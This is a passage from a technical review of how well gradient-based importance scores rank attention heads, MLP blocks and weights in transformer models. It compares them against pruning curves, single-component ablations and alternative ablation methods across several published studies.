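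Another remedy is to balance the weights before computing the norms. For each pair, we multiply the smaller matrix and divide the larger one by the square root of the ratio of their norms. Every equivalent version of a pair has the same balanced version, so the ranking no longer depends on which version we start from. For head B this gives two weights of 0.71 and a raw norm of 1.24, below A's 1.75. Balancing made the two rankings select the same heads in every audit, including ELECTRA's, but Kim warns that removing these heads can still damage the model.

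Kim also derives a score that stays the same under any invertible mixing. It measures the gradient with respect to the product of two matrices, such as $W_VW_O$, and keeps only the part that can be produced by changing the two matrices. In the one-number example, this is the slope of the loss with respect to $W_VW_O$, which has magnitude 1.75 for both heads, although head A writes twice as much as head B and has twice the mask gradient. Like the raw norm, the score leaves out how far removing a head would move its weights.

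Kim recommends checking any other score by rescaling a copy of the model, confirming that its outputs match the original's, and comparing the heads the score selects in each. If the selection changes with scales between 0.5 and 2, Kim advises balancing the weights first or switching to a score that rescaling does not affect.

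## Removing heads and weights in the order of their scores

Most of the evidence for importance scores comes from pruning. Researchers remove a model's components one step at a time, starting with the lowest scores, and measure performance after each step. A pruning curve plots performance against the share of components removed. With a good ranking, the curve stays flat until many components have been removed, because the ones removed first aren't needed to maintain performance.

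### What a pruning curve can show

Each point on the curve depends only on which components have been removed, so different rankings can produce the same point. Suppose we remove the 58 lowest-scoring of BERT's 144 heads (40%). Reversing the order within those 58 and within the remaining 86 would give the same pruned model, even though the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.44. A curve with several points constrains the ranking more, but it still doesn't depend on the order of heads removed between one point and the next.

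The curve also contains little information about the order of the highest-scoring heads, because the model has usually stopped working by the time they are removed. That is fine for an engineer who wants a smaller model, but it makes the curve much less useful to an interpretability researcher looking for the five heads behind a behavior.

Because the removals accumulate, the curve measures joint effects. Two heads that can compensate for each other may each correctly get a low score, yet removing both can do great damage, so the curve can drop suddenly even when the individual scores were right. If most of the heads are dispensable, many orders will give a flat start, including a random one, so a flat start doesn't prove that the scores were right.

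The performance measure can also hide damage. If the probability of the right answer to a two-choice question falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 but accuracy stays the same. A plot of accuracy may therefore make a score that predicts changes in loss look better or worse than it is.

### The first curves for attention heads

Michel and colleagues made gradient scores popular for attention heads with plots of model performance against the percentage of heads removed. They ranked heads by the mask gradient, normalized within each layer, and removed 10% of the total at a time without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the 288 heads in their translation model and about 40% of the 144 in BERT, or about 58 heads in each, with no noticeable loss of performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

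Michel and colleagues drew a second curve for each model, in which they ordered the heads by removing each one on its own and measuring the change in translation quality or accuracy. The gradient order gave better results. This is surprising, because the usual argument for the mask gradient is that it approximates the effect of removing one head. If it did only that, the order based on measured effects should have worked better. That order also had an advantage, since the effects were measured on the same test data as the curves, while the gradients came from other data.

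One likely reason is noise. Most encoder heads in the translation model had no statistically significant effect when removed alone, so their order may be largely accidental. The gradient of the loss is a more sensitive measure because it also reflects changes in probability that don't change the chosen words. The rankings also treat signs differently. Ranking by real removals puts heads whose removal happened to improve the test score first, while the gradient score uses an absolute value, so heads with a large effect in either direction are removed later. Normalizing scores within each layer may also have helped by spreading the removals across the model. Michel and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

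Whatever the reason for this result, a pruning curve can't show whether gradients accurately predict the effect of removing a single head or weight, because the score that predicts those effects less accurately may still produce the better pruned model.

A curve for the whole model can also hide large differences between its parts. The translation model has three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation, and from the translation back to the source. Removing more than 60% of the translation-to-source heads ruined the translations. With only 20% of the heads left in either of the other two groups, the model still scored around 30 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 36 when intact.

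The flat start of the pruning curve develops during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller translation model at different stages of its training. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their scores. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score.

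### A 66-billion-parameter model

Bansal and colleagues used the same score to prune OPT-66B. They ranked the heads separately for each of 14 tasks and each number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, one or five), then removed heads 10% at a time. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads, or roughly 15.7 billion parameters, were gone. On two tasks, accuracy without worked examples was higher with 70% of the heads removed than with none removed.

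For the 64 MLP blocks, which they ranked by real removals, the limit was about 20% without worked examples and 10% with them. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP blocks together lowered average accuracy without worked examples by 5 percentage points. One MLP block has about 680 million parameters and one head has under 5 million, so removing a block takes away far more than removing a head. The difference between the limits for heads and MLP blocks therefore isn't evidence that gradients rank better than real removals.

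The 70% figure shows that OPT-66B can do these tasks without many of its heads, but it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. Each ranking also came from the task used to test it. When Bansal and colleagues combined the scores from all 14 datasets into one ranking and tested it on two other datasets, it carried over "to varying degrees".

### Random and reversed orders

Removing heads in random order shows how much of a flat accuracy curve is due to redundant heads rather than good scores. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, found that they could prune a large fraction of heads at random with limited effect on accuracy, in both BERT and a standard transformer. Choosing heads by their location brought little benefit. For example, pruning BERT's bottom layers, which earlier studies had rated as more important,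 did no more harm than pruning the top ones. It did help, however, to spare the middle layers and avoid pruning consecutive layers.

Budhraja and colleagues tested importance based on a head's position and role, so their result doesn't directly refute gradient scores. They also fine-tuned models after pruning, and found that the remaining heads compensated roughly equally. But given their result, removing 30% of the heads without hurting performance is weak evidence for a score unless removing a random 30% does worse.

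Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, pruned heads by gradient score in two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, which they used to label parts of speech, named entities and the details of travel requests. After fine-tuning a model, they summed the absolute gradients at each head on a development set and normalized the sums within each layer. They then pruned the lowest-ranked head and fine-tuned again, then the lowest two, and so on up to 12, and reported the best result. The best pruned model beat the full model in 88 of 96 part-of-speech comparisons.

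Taking the best of several attempts exaggerates the benefit. If results vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of 12 will be about 0.16 points above average even if pruning does nothing. The average gains on part-of-speech tagging were 0.15 points for mBERT and 0.17 for XLM-R when the training data included the test language. When it didn't, the gains were 0.91 and 1.78 points, which are harder to explain this way.

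The comparison with other pruning orders is fairer, because Ma and colleagues also took the best of up to 12 attempts for random heads and for the highest-ranked ones. The table shows changes in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100. Each figure is an average of their published mBERT results over eight test languages, with English as the source language.

| Heads pruned | Named entities, new language | Named entities, language in training data | Parts of speech, new language | Parts of speech, language in training data |
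|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked | +1.41 | +0.32 | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| Random | −1.24 | −0.96 | −0.64 | −0.12 |
| Highest-ranked | −1.47 | −0.85 | −3.44 | −0.13 |

Pruning the lowest-ranked heads gave better results than random pruning in all four columns, so the ranking identified heads that could be removed from these models. Pruning the highest-ranked heads was about as harmful as random pruning, except for the −3.44, which comes mostly from a 22.29-point drop on Japanese. Here too the evidence supports the bottom of the ranking more than the top, but it isn't conclusive about the top because the best of 12 attempts may be the one that removed a single head, and the random order came from only one seed.

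### Scoring again after every removal

A ranking computed once can become outdated as heads are removed. Greedy-Gnorm, the method of Guo and Sheridan, therefore recomputes its product of gradient norms after every removal. Each step deletes the lowest-scoring head, including its part of the output matrix, and measures accuracy. This continues until no heads are left, and the user picks a stopping point just before accuracy starts to fall steeply. Guo and Sheridan tested the method on four models, each with a different classification task. The number of heads removed in the table is calculated from the parameter counts they report.

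| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of financial news | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT, inference between sentences | 3 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |

ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so removing one head removes it from every layer. The other three models lost well over half their heads, and only RoBERTa stayed close to its original accuracy. BERT's error rate rose from 3.18% to 9.92%, and XLM-RoBERTa's from 0.27% to 9.03%. These results therefore show how slowly performance declines under heavy pruning, and are not comparable with the 40% of heads that Michel and colleagues removed from BERT without noticeable loss.

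Guo and Sheridan compared Greedy-Gnorm with four other orders for removing heads. Two ranked heads by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, computed once on the intact model. One of these went from highest to lowest entropy and the other from lowest to highest. The third was Greedy-Gnorm in reverse, always removing the head with the highest score, and the fourth was random. Greedy-Gnorm kept more accuracy than attention entropy on all four models. It also usually beat random removal, most clearly when more than 75% of the heads were gone. The reversed version made accuracy collapse after only modest pruning, so the score does distinguish the most important heads from the least important.

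None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of recomputing the scores. Greedy-Gnorm differs from attention entropy both in its score and in how often it computes it. Separating the two effects would require computing the same gradient product once, pruning in that fixed order, and comparing the resulting curve with Greedy-Gnorm's. Guo and Sheridan show that removing one head changes the query gradients elsewhere in BERT, but gradients can change without changing the ranking, for example if every head's score halved.

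Better evidence for rescoring comes from experiments with other scores. In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) scored heads by removing them instead of using gradients, on a model that translates five languages into English. At each step they tried removing each remaining head in turn, measured translation quality, and deleted the head whose removal did the least harm. Removing all 96 encoder heads this way requires translating the development set 4,656 times. They used that set to choose the heads and separate test data to draw the curves.

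This order gave better curves than three measures based on attention weights, and all four beat a random order. About 30% of the heads could be removed with little loss and no retraining. Ranking heads by the effect of actually removing them therefore worked best here, but it did worse than gradients in the experiment by Michel and colleagues. One difference is that Kim and colleagues repeated the measurements after each deletion, so a backup head could rise in the ranking once the head it duplicated was gone. But the two studies also used different models and compared different scores, so this doesn't show that repeated removals would beat a repeated gradient score.

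The direct comparison between fixed and recomputed gradient scores comes from image networks. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without retraining, fixed scores did clearly worse than scores recomputed after each step. In the larger ResNet-101, they compared removing 10,000 filters at once with removing 100 at a time. After fine-tuning, the error rate was 25.3% with the single step and 24.62% with gradual pruning. Gradual pruning also allowed retraining between removals, so only the ResNet-18 comparison isolates the effect of recomputing scores.

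Recomputing a score doesn't correct it if it measures the wrong thing. Greedy-Gnorm still gives low scores to heads with sharply focused attention, and its scores still depend on how a head divides its scale between the value and output matrices. The ELECTRA model that Kim pruned by raw gradient norm failed, which shows that a ranking can be badly wrong even with a model's original weights.

### How well Taylor scores match real removals in image networks

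Pruning papers often call first-order estimates Taylor scores. Molchanov and colleagues tested their scores on three large image classifiers. They set each filter to zero in turn, measured the squared change in loss, and compared the ranking by that change with the ranking by squared mask gradient. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Mask gradient, all layers together | Mask gradient, average within a layer | Weight size, all layers together |
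|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.300 |

The mask gradient ranked filters much more accurately than the size of their weights did. The correlations were lower within layers, which suggests that part of the overall agreement comes from differences between layers. For VGG11-BN the ranking was almost perfect, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the effects, was only 0.798. So a score can rank components correctly without accurately predicting how large an effect each removal will have.

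These results may not apply to attention heads. First-order estimates generally work better for small changes, and each filter in a large image network is one of thousands, while BERT has only 144 heads. The placement of the multipliers also mattered a lot in these networks because they use a normalization step that transformers don't apply to individual heads.

The method of combining gradients within a component also affects how well the scores predict the effect of removing it. Molchanov and colleagues found that summing the signed weight-gradient products over a large set of weights gave a very low correlation with the actual effects of removal. They attribute this to the average gradient approaching zero once training has converged. Squaring each product before summing prevents positive and negative products from canceling. This version reached a correlation of 0.874 on ResNet-101, compared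 with 0.965 for the mask gradient.

On ResNet-18, the curvature score from Optimal Brain Damage correlated well with the effects of real removals, yet pruning by it worked poorly. Molchanov and colleagues explain that they squared the score when computing the correlation, to match the squared changes in loss, but kept its sign when pruning, as the original method prescribes. They therefore removed filters with large negative scores first. Removing these filters should have lowered the loss, but it made the network unstable.

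Retraining weakens the connection further. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the Taylor scores of the removed parameters with the network's accuracy after retraining, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.046. For pruning by weight size, the correlation was −0.006. Neither differs significantly from zero (the p-values are 0.39 and 0.91), so the more natural reading is that neither score predicted accuracy after retraining. The paper instead concludes that Taylor pruning fails this test and pruning by weight size behaves as expected, because the correlation should be negative if removing important parameters lowers accuracy.

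### Removing groups of weights from language models

*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) removes whole structures from a large language model. It first finds groups of weights that must be removed together, such as the query, key, value and output weights of one head. It then scores each group with weight-gradient products computed on only ten short text samples, removes the lowest-scoring groups, and fine-tunes the pruned model.

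The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text after removing 20% of its parameters and before any fine-tuning. Lower perplexity is better.

| Order of removal | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 12.62 |
| Smallest weights first | 582.41 |
| Random | 27.51 |
| Weight-gradient product, added up with signs within each weight structure | 22.28 |
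| Weight-gradient product, absolute value taken for each weight | 19.09 |

Removal by gradient score worked better than random removal, but removing the smallest weights first worked far worse than random. A method that outperforms pruning by weight size may therefore have achieved very little, so random order is the more useful baseline.

Summing the absolute values of the weight-gradient products worked better than summing the signed products, which can cancel. This is hard to reconcile with the first-order argument, because the signed sum over a matrix is the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing that matrix, while the sum of absolute values is only an upper bound on the estimate's size. The sum of absolute values may work better because the signed estimate is unreliable when it comes from ten samples and an average gradient, much as Molchanov and colleagues found for large sets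 of weights.

For LLaMA-13B, pruned by the same 20%, fine-tuning reduced the advantage over random removal from 3.23 to 1.66 in perplexity, but only from 4.7 to 4.2 percentage points in average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks.

*MoreauPruner* reports that small changes to the weights can alter plain gradient scores enough to change which groups are pruned. *TriSP* (2026), a paper on a later pruning method, notes that LLM-Pruner also has a memory problem because it must store a gradient for every weight in the model. Two successors, LoRAPrune and DyLoRA-Prune, instead compute their Taylor scores from small adapter matrices added for fine-tuning. This way, LoRAPrune can prune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

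### Scoring individual weights

Other methods remove individual weights wherever they occur. A common baseline is Wanda, a 2023 method that uses no gradients. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input. This score estimates how much removing the weight would change its layer's output, whether or not that change affects the loss.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, added a gradient term to Wanda's score and called the method GBLM-Pruner:

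$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2 + \alpha\,|W_{ij}|\,\|G_{ij}\|_p$$

Here $X_j$ collects the weight's inputs over all the calibration text, the sample used for scoring, and $G_{ij}$ collects the weight's gradients, one for each of 128 text sequences. The constant $\alpha$, set to 100, balances the two terms. With $p = 1$, the norm adds up the absolute gradients, so the second term is proportional to the mean absolute product of weight and gradient, which is the score of Michel and colleagues applied to a single weight.

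Das and colleagues also tried each part separately. The table gives perplexity after removing half the weights of LLaMA-2 7B.

| Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 5.47 |
| Weight size | 16.03 |
| Weight × gradient summed with signs over sequences | 119.72 |
| Weight × sum of absolute gradients ($p = 1$) | 7.17 |
| Weight × root of summed squared gradients ($p = 2$) | 7.09 |
| Wanda | 6.92 |
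| Wanda plus gradient term ($p = 1$) | 6.86 |

Michel and colleagues called the absolute value crucial but didn't test that claim, and this experiment supports it for individual weights. Gradients from different sequences mostly cancel in the signed sum, and what remains is largely noise. Multiplying each weight by that sum therefore ranks the weights much worse than ignoring gradients.

The gradient score was far better than weight size alone, but Wanda, which needs no backward pass, did slightly better. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the gradient score with $p = 2$ and Wanda were nearly equal, at 5.96 and 5.97. Measuring the damage to one layer's output was thus about as useful as estimating the damage to the loss.

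Das and colleagues present their formula as an extension of Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 successor to Optimal Brain Damage that also adjusts the remaining weights. But their derivation gives a different formula, the square of Wanda's score minus the product of the weight and its signed gradient, so the formula they use is based more on experiment than on the derivation. They report that a version with a minus sign failed, with perplexities above 9,000. That version doesn't test the derived formula, because it subtracted the norm of the gradients, which is never negative. It therefore gave low scores to weights with large gradients and removed them first.

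### Whether the gradient term improves on Wanda

For LLaMA-2 7B, adding the gradient term lowered perplexity from 6.92 to 6.86. Pruning with Wanda had raised perplexity by 1.45, so the gradient term undid about 4% of that increase. The gain is probably real, since five samples of calibration text gave perplexities between 6.86 and 6.89. Perplexity fell by 0.09 on the 13B model and 0.05 on the 70B model.

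The improvements on other tests are also mostly small, and the larger ones need careful interpretation. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, average accuracy on five knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 46.31% with Wanda to 47.58% with the gradient term. Most of that gain comes from one four-choice science test, where accuracy rose from 25.25% to 29.80%. The intact model scored 23.23% on that test, below chance, so the improvement can't come from preserving an ability the model had. The average gain on the other four tests was about 0.45 points.

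Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Wanda++*, tested GBLM-Pruner alongside a variant that needs less computation. The variant uses the gradient of the size of one transformer block's output instead of the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't need a backward pass through the whole model. The table compares perplexities. In the 2:4 pattern, which some GPUs can run faster, two of every four neighboring weights are zero.

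| Model and pattern | Wanda | With loss gradient (GBLM-Pruner) | With one-block gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B, any half of the weights | 7.26 | 7.15 | 7.18 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, any half | 9.99 | 9.90 | 9.92 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, any half | 12.37 | 10.75 | 10.78 |
| LLaMA-1 7B, 2:4 | 11.53 | 11.33 | 11.46 |
| LLaMA-1 30B, 2:4 | 6.90 | 6.87 | 6.93 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, 2:4 | 28.04 | 24.75 | 24.77 |

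The gradient term helped a lot on OpenLLaMA 3B, the smallest model, and very little on the others. Surprisingly, the two kinds of gradient gave similar results, even though the one-block gradient contains no information about the right answers or about later layers. If the benefit came from predicting changes in the loss, the gradient of the loss should have had a clearer advantage.

The full Wanda++ method improves on Wanda much more, lowering perplexity by up to 32%, but it also adjusts the remaining weights to restore each block's original output. The 32% gain was for OpenLLaMA 3B with the 2:4 pattern, where adjusting the weights lowered perplexity by 31% without any gradient term in the score. The gradient term and the weight adjustment can also reinforce each other. For LLaMA-1 7B with the same pattern, the gradient term alone lowered perplexity by only 0.07, but adding it to the weight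 adjustment lowered perplexity from 10.78 to 9.43. For LLaMA-1 13B, adding it to the weight adjustment changed perplexity by just 0.14.

The two groups disagree about heavier pruning. Das and colleagues report that GBLM-Pruner beat Wanda at every level of pruning they tried on two larger models. Yang and colleagues found that it did worse than Wanda with 60% of the weights removed (10.37 against 9.71), better at 70% (54.60 against 76.17) and worse again at 80%, where both pruned models were useless. The groups also disagree about how long the method takes. Das and colleagues report 71 seconds for computing the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues ran the published code on a newer GPU and needed 5,801 seconds for gradients and pruning together, compared with 55 for Wanda.

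Mishra (2026), in *F-WANDA*, uses gradients to decide how many weights each neuron keeps. Wanda removes the same share of every neuron's incoming weights. Multiplying all of a neuron's scores by one gradient factor would not change which weights Wanda removes, because it only compares weights that feed the same neuron. Mishra therefore keeps Wanda's ranking but makes the number of weights kept for each neuron proportional to the root mean square of the loss gradient at its output.

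On LLaMA-2 7B with half the weights removed, perplexity fell only from 6.92 with Wanda to 6.85, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 41.5% to 43.1%. The intact model scores 45.3%, so this recovers about two fifths of the accuracy lost with Wanda. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The extra backward pass raised pruning time for the smaller model from 5 to 12 minutes and doubled peak memory.

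Mishra also replaced the mean squared gradient with the square of the mean gradient. Accuracy fell to 41.6%, and the gain almost disappeared. Drawing answers from the model's own predictions, as the true Fisher information requires, gave 43.2%, practically the same as using the actual text. So, as in the experiments of Das and colleagues, the useful information was in the size of the gradients on separate pieces of text, and averaging the signed gradients lost it.

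Choices unrelated to gradients can matter more than the gradient term. GBLM-Pruner, like Wanda, ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same neuron. When Das and colleagues used the same score but ranked all the weights in a layer together, perplexity rose from 6.86 to 7.45, about ten times the difference that the gradient term made.

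## Comparing gradient norms with ablation, one component at a time

A pruning curve tests a whole ranking at once, so it can't show which components a gradient score misranks. That requires ablating each component separately and comparing the effect with its score. Ye did this for the raw gradient norm in February 2026, using transformers small enough to ablate every component.

### Ye's two tasks

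Ye's models have four layers, each with four heads and one MLP block, which makes 20 components. Some learned to reverse a list of numbers and others to sort one. Ye scored each component by its raw gradient norm on lists longer than those used in training. He then replaced each component's output with its mean and measured the drop in accuracy.

The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The average correlation on sorting was only 0.27, and individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The norm mostly ranked early layers too high and late layers too low.

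A correlation over 20 components is noisy. Between unrelated orderings, it averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the model at −0.18 is weak evidence that the norm can reverse the true order. Ten values with that standard deviation would typically span about 0.7, and Ye's span 0.82, so the differences between the sorting models may be little more than chance. The average over the ten models is more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.07, and it indicates real but weak agreement.

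Differences between layers alone could produce a low correlation. Suppose three heads in an early layer have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 and gradient norms of 4, 5 and 6, while three heads in a late layer have effects of 4, 5 and 6 and norms of 1, 2 and 3. The norm ranks the heads correctly within each layer, but the correlation over all six is −0.54. In Ye's sorting models, the average norm of a head drops in the later layers. Correlations within each layer would show how much of the mismatch comes from this drop, although they would be even noisier with only five components per layer.

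### Does redundancy explain the mismatch?

Ye attributes the failure to the overrated components, which he calls Gradient Bloats, being able to substitute for each other. Ablating one lowers accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points, while ablating a model's whole set lowers it by 43.8.

It is fairer to compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses. Ye's cutoff selected an average of 3.5 attention heads per model, whose single losses would add up to about 11 points, a quarter of the joint loss. If every set also included all four MLP blocks, the sum would be about 23 points, and the joint loss would be 1.9 times that. The components do seem to back each other up, but the joint loss is only roughly two to four times the sum.

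Even this may be slightly too high, because Ye chose these components partly for their small effects when ablated alone. Some of those effects will have looked small by chance, so measuring them again on new lists would probably raise the average.

Redundancy can explain why ablating an overrated component has little effect, but not why its gradient norm is large. When either of two heads is enough for the task, as in the earlier example, the gradient and the effect of ablating one head are both close to zero, so the two measures agree. Early components may have large norms because every later layer receives their output, so a small change in it can spread widely. The mismatch may also arise because the raw norm ignores how far ablation moves the component's output.

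The group results also make it unclear which ranking was wrong. Ablating the underrated components (Ye's Hidden Heroes) as a group lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, less than the 43.8 for the overrated ones (the Bloats). If the aim is to find components that matter as a group, the Bloats' high gradient-norm ranking was correct and the single ablations were misleading. The evidence for this is thin, because the 36.4-point drop has a spread of ±22.8 points. If that is a standard deviation over ten models, the standard error is about 7 points, roughly the size of the gap between the groups. The comparison also depends on how many components each group contains.

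### What other gradient scores might have shown

Ye describes the result as a failure of gradient attribution in general, but he tested only the raw gradient norm. Rescaling a head's weights in a way that preserves the model's outputs changes the raw norm but not the activation-gradient product. The product also accounts for the size of a component's output, so it would rank late components in the sorting models higher if they write larger vectors than early ones. It would still be a first-order estimate and would still miss backup components. Computing it on the same 20 components would take one more set of backward passes.

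No published study seems to have repeated Ye's comparison in a pretrained language model. The nearest experiments use other gradients or score other parts of the model. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests the activation-gradient product on tokens in the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiment shrinks one token's residual-stream vector at one layer by a chosen fraction and measures the fall in the log-probability of the right answer to a school mathematics problem. The median fall was within about 10% of the product's prediction.

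This is encouraging for the product, but the experiment covered only eight worked solutions and kept only the quarter of token-and-layer combinations where full removal had the largest effect. That selection excludes any case where the product predicts a large effect but removal does almost nothing, which is the kind of error Ye found for the norm. Individual tokens can also have large errors even when the median is good.

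In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads in four language models, using words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. English "it", for instance, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to. For each head, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight from one word to another, such as from the pronoun to its noun. They then set that weight to 0.99 and checked whether the model chose the right pronoun more often.

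The table gives average precision, which is 1 if the gradient ranks every helpful combination of head and link above all the others. A random ranking would score roughly the fraction of combinations that are helpful.

| Loss used for the gradient | EuroLLM 1.7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of the right pronoun | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Log-probability of the best wrong pronoun minus that of the right one | 0.444 | 0.544 | 0.314 |
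| Gap in probability, ignored once the right pronoun leads by a set margin | 0.536 | 0.584 | 0.451 |

The ordinary language-model loss was almost useless here, while a loss that compares the candidate pronouns worked moderately well. This is probably because some heads make every pronoun more probable, which lowers the ordinary loss without helping the model choose between them. On another task, choosing the right auxiliary verb, the ordinary loss did much better, scoring 0.356 against 0.483 for the best loss in the table. A gradient score can therefore disagree with an intervention simply because the two measure different outcomes. This may partly affect Ye's comparison too, since he computed gradients from the loss but measured the effect of ablations on accuracy.

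Maka and colleagues increased attention instead of removing heads, so their results don't show how well gradients predict ablation. They used the gradient only to pick the most promising combinations, then tested those by intervention, which cut the computation by more than 96%.

### Ablating the wrong slice

The interventions used as the reference in all these comparisons can also be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it wasn't removing heads, because it zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the attention layer's output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. The correct method zeroes the head's 64 numbers before the output matrix is applied.

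Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, where the model is given four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

Gradient scores can contain the same mistake if the program places its gates after the output matrix. A misplaced gate and a misplaced ablation would both act on the same slice of the layer's output, so their scores could agree closely while both being wrong about the heads. Good agreement between a gradient and an ablation therefore doesn't prove that either was implemented correctly. Huang's program checks directly that the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers at the input to the output matrix.

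Accuracy can also fail to reflect the effect of a correct ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the addition problems that Huang used as a control task. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero, and near 100%, as with pruning curves, a model can lose a lot of confidence with little change in accuracy. Huang ranked the heads using the log-probability of the right answer because it can still fall in both cases.

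With the correct ablation and this measure, the results were reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the rankings from two separate halves of the data. On data not used to choose the heads, removing one of the top five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of these other heads matched the effect of the top five. Ye's joint ablations need a similar control, because removing several components from a model with only 20 may do great damage regardless of which ones they are.

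Huang found less evidence that the five heads are specialized for copying. Removing them hurt copying more than addition, but removing random heads produced as large a difference in 7.8% of draws, and in 27.4% when Huang repeated the test with more examples. A real, repeatable ablation effect can therefore reflect general disruption rather than specialization.

### Choosing the replacement value

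Part of that disruption comes from the value that replaces the head's output. Li and Janson call this part spoofing and separate it from deletion, the loss of the information the component provided about this input. Only deletion measures how much the model depends on the component. In spoofing, the replacement value may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

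Suppose a head outputs 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half, and replacing its output raises the loss by the square of the difference between the replacement and the original.

| Replacement | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 101 |
| The output on a randomly chosen input (resample ablation) | 2 |
| The mean, 10 | 1 |

No constant does better than the mean here, so the other 100 points under zero ablation come from spoofing, as does one of the two points under resample ablation.

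In a real model the best constant needn't be the mean. Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M_A(x, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

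For the median component of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this standard, most of the damage the usual methods measure comes from spoofing. The choice of method also affects how components rank. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with activation patching, higher than mean or zero ablation.

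The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less for the total damage from removing a large set of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between the accuracy drops from zero-ablating and mean-ablating the top 10% of components for a task. Those correlations compare sets across pairs of tasks, so they don't contradict the weaker agreement on how to rank single components.

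Optimal ablation takes more compute than a gradient score because every component needs its own search. It also doesn't prevent other heads from compensating for the ablated component, since the search selects the value that lets the rest of the model, including any backup heads, perform best.

### Later layers that compensate

Researchers call this takeover self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output raises the logit (the score) of the correct next token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

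In one experiment, researchers replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B, an open language model, with its output on unrelated text, and averaged the results over a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads, this worsened the prediction by less than the head's direct effect, because the rest of the model compensated. The same happened in other model families. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change after ablation.

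In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that layers compensate for each other even in models trained without dropout. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected had caused the backups in GPT-2 small, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

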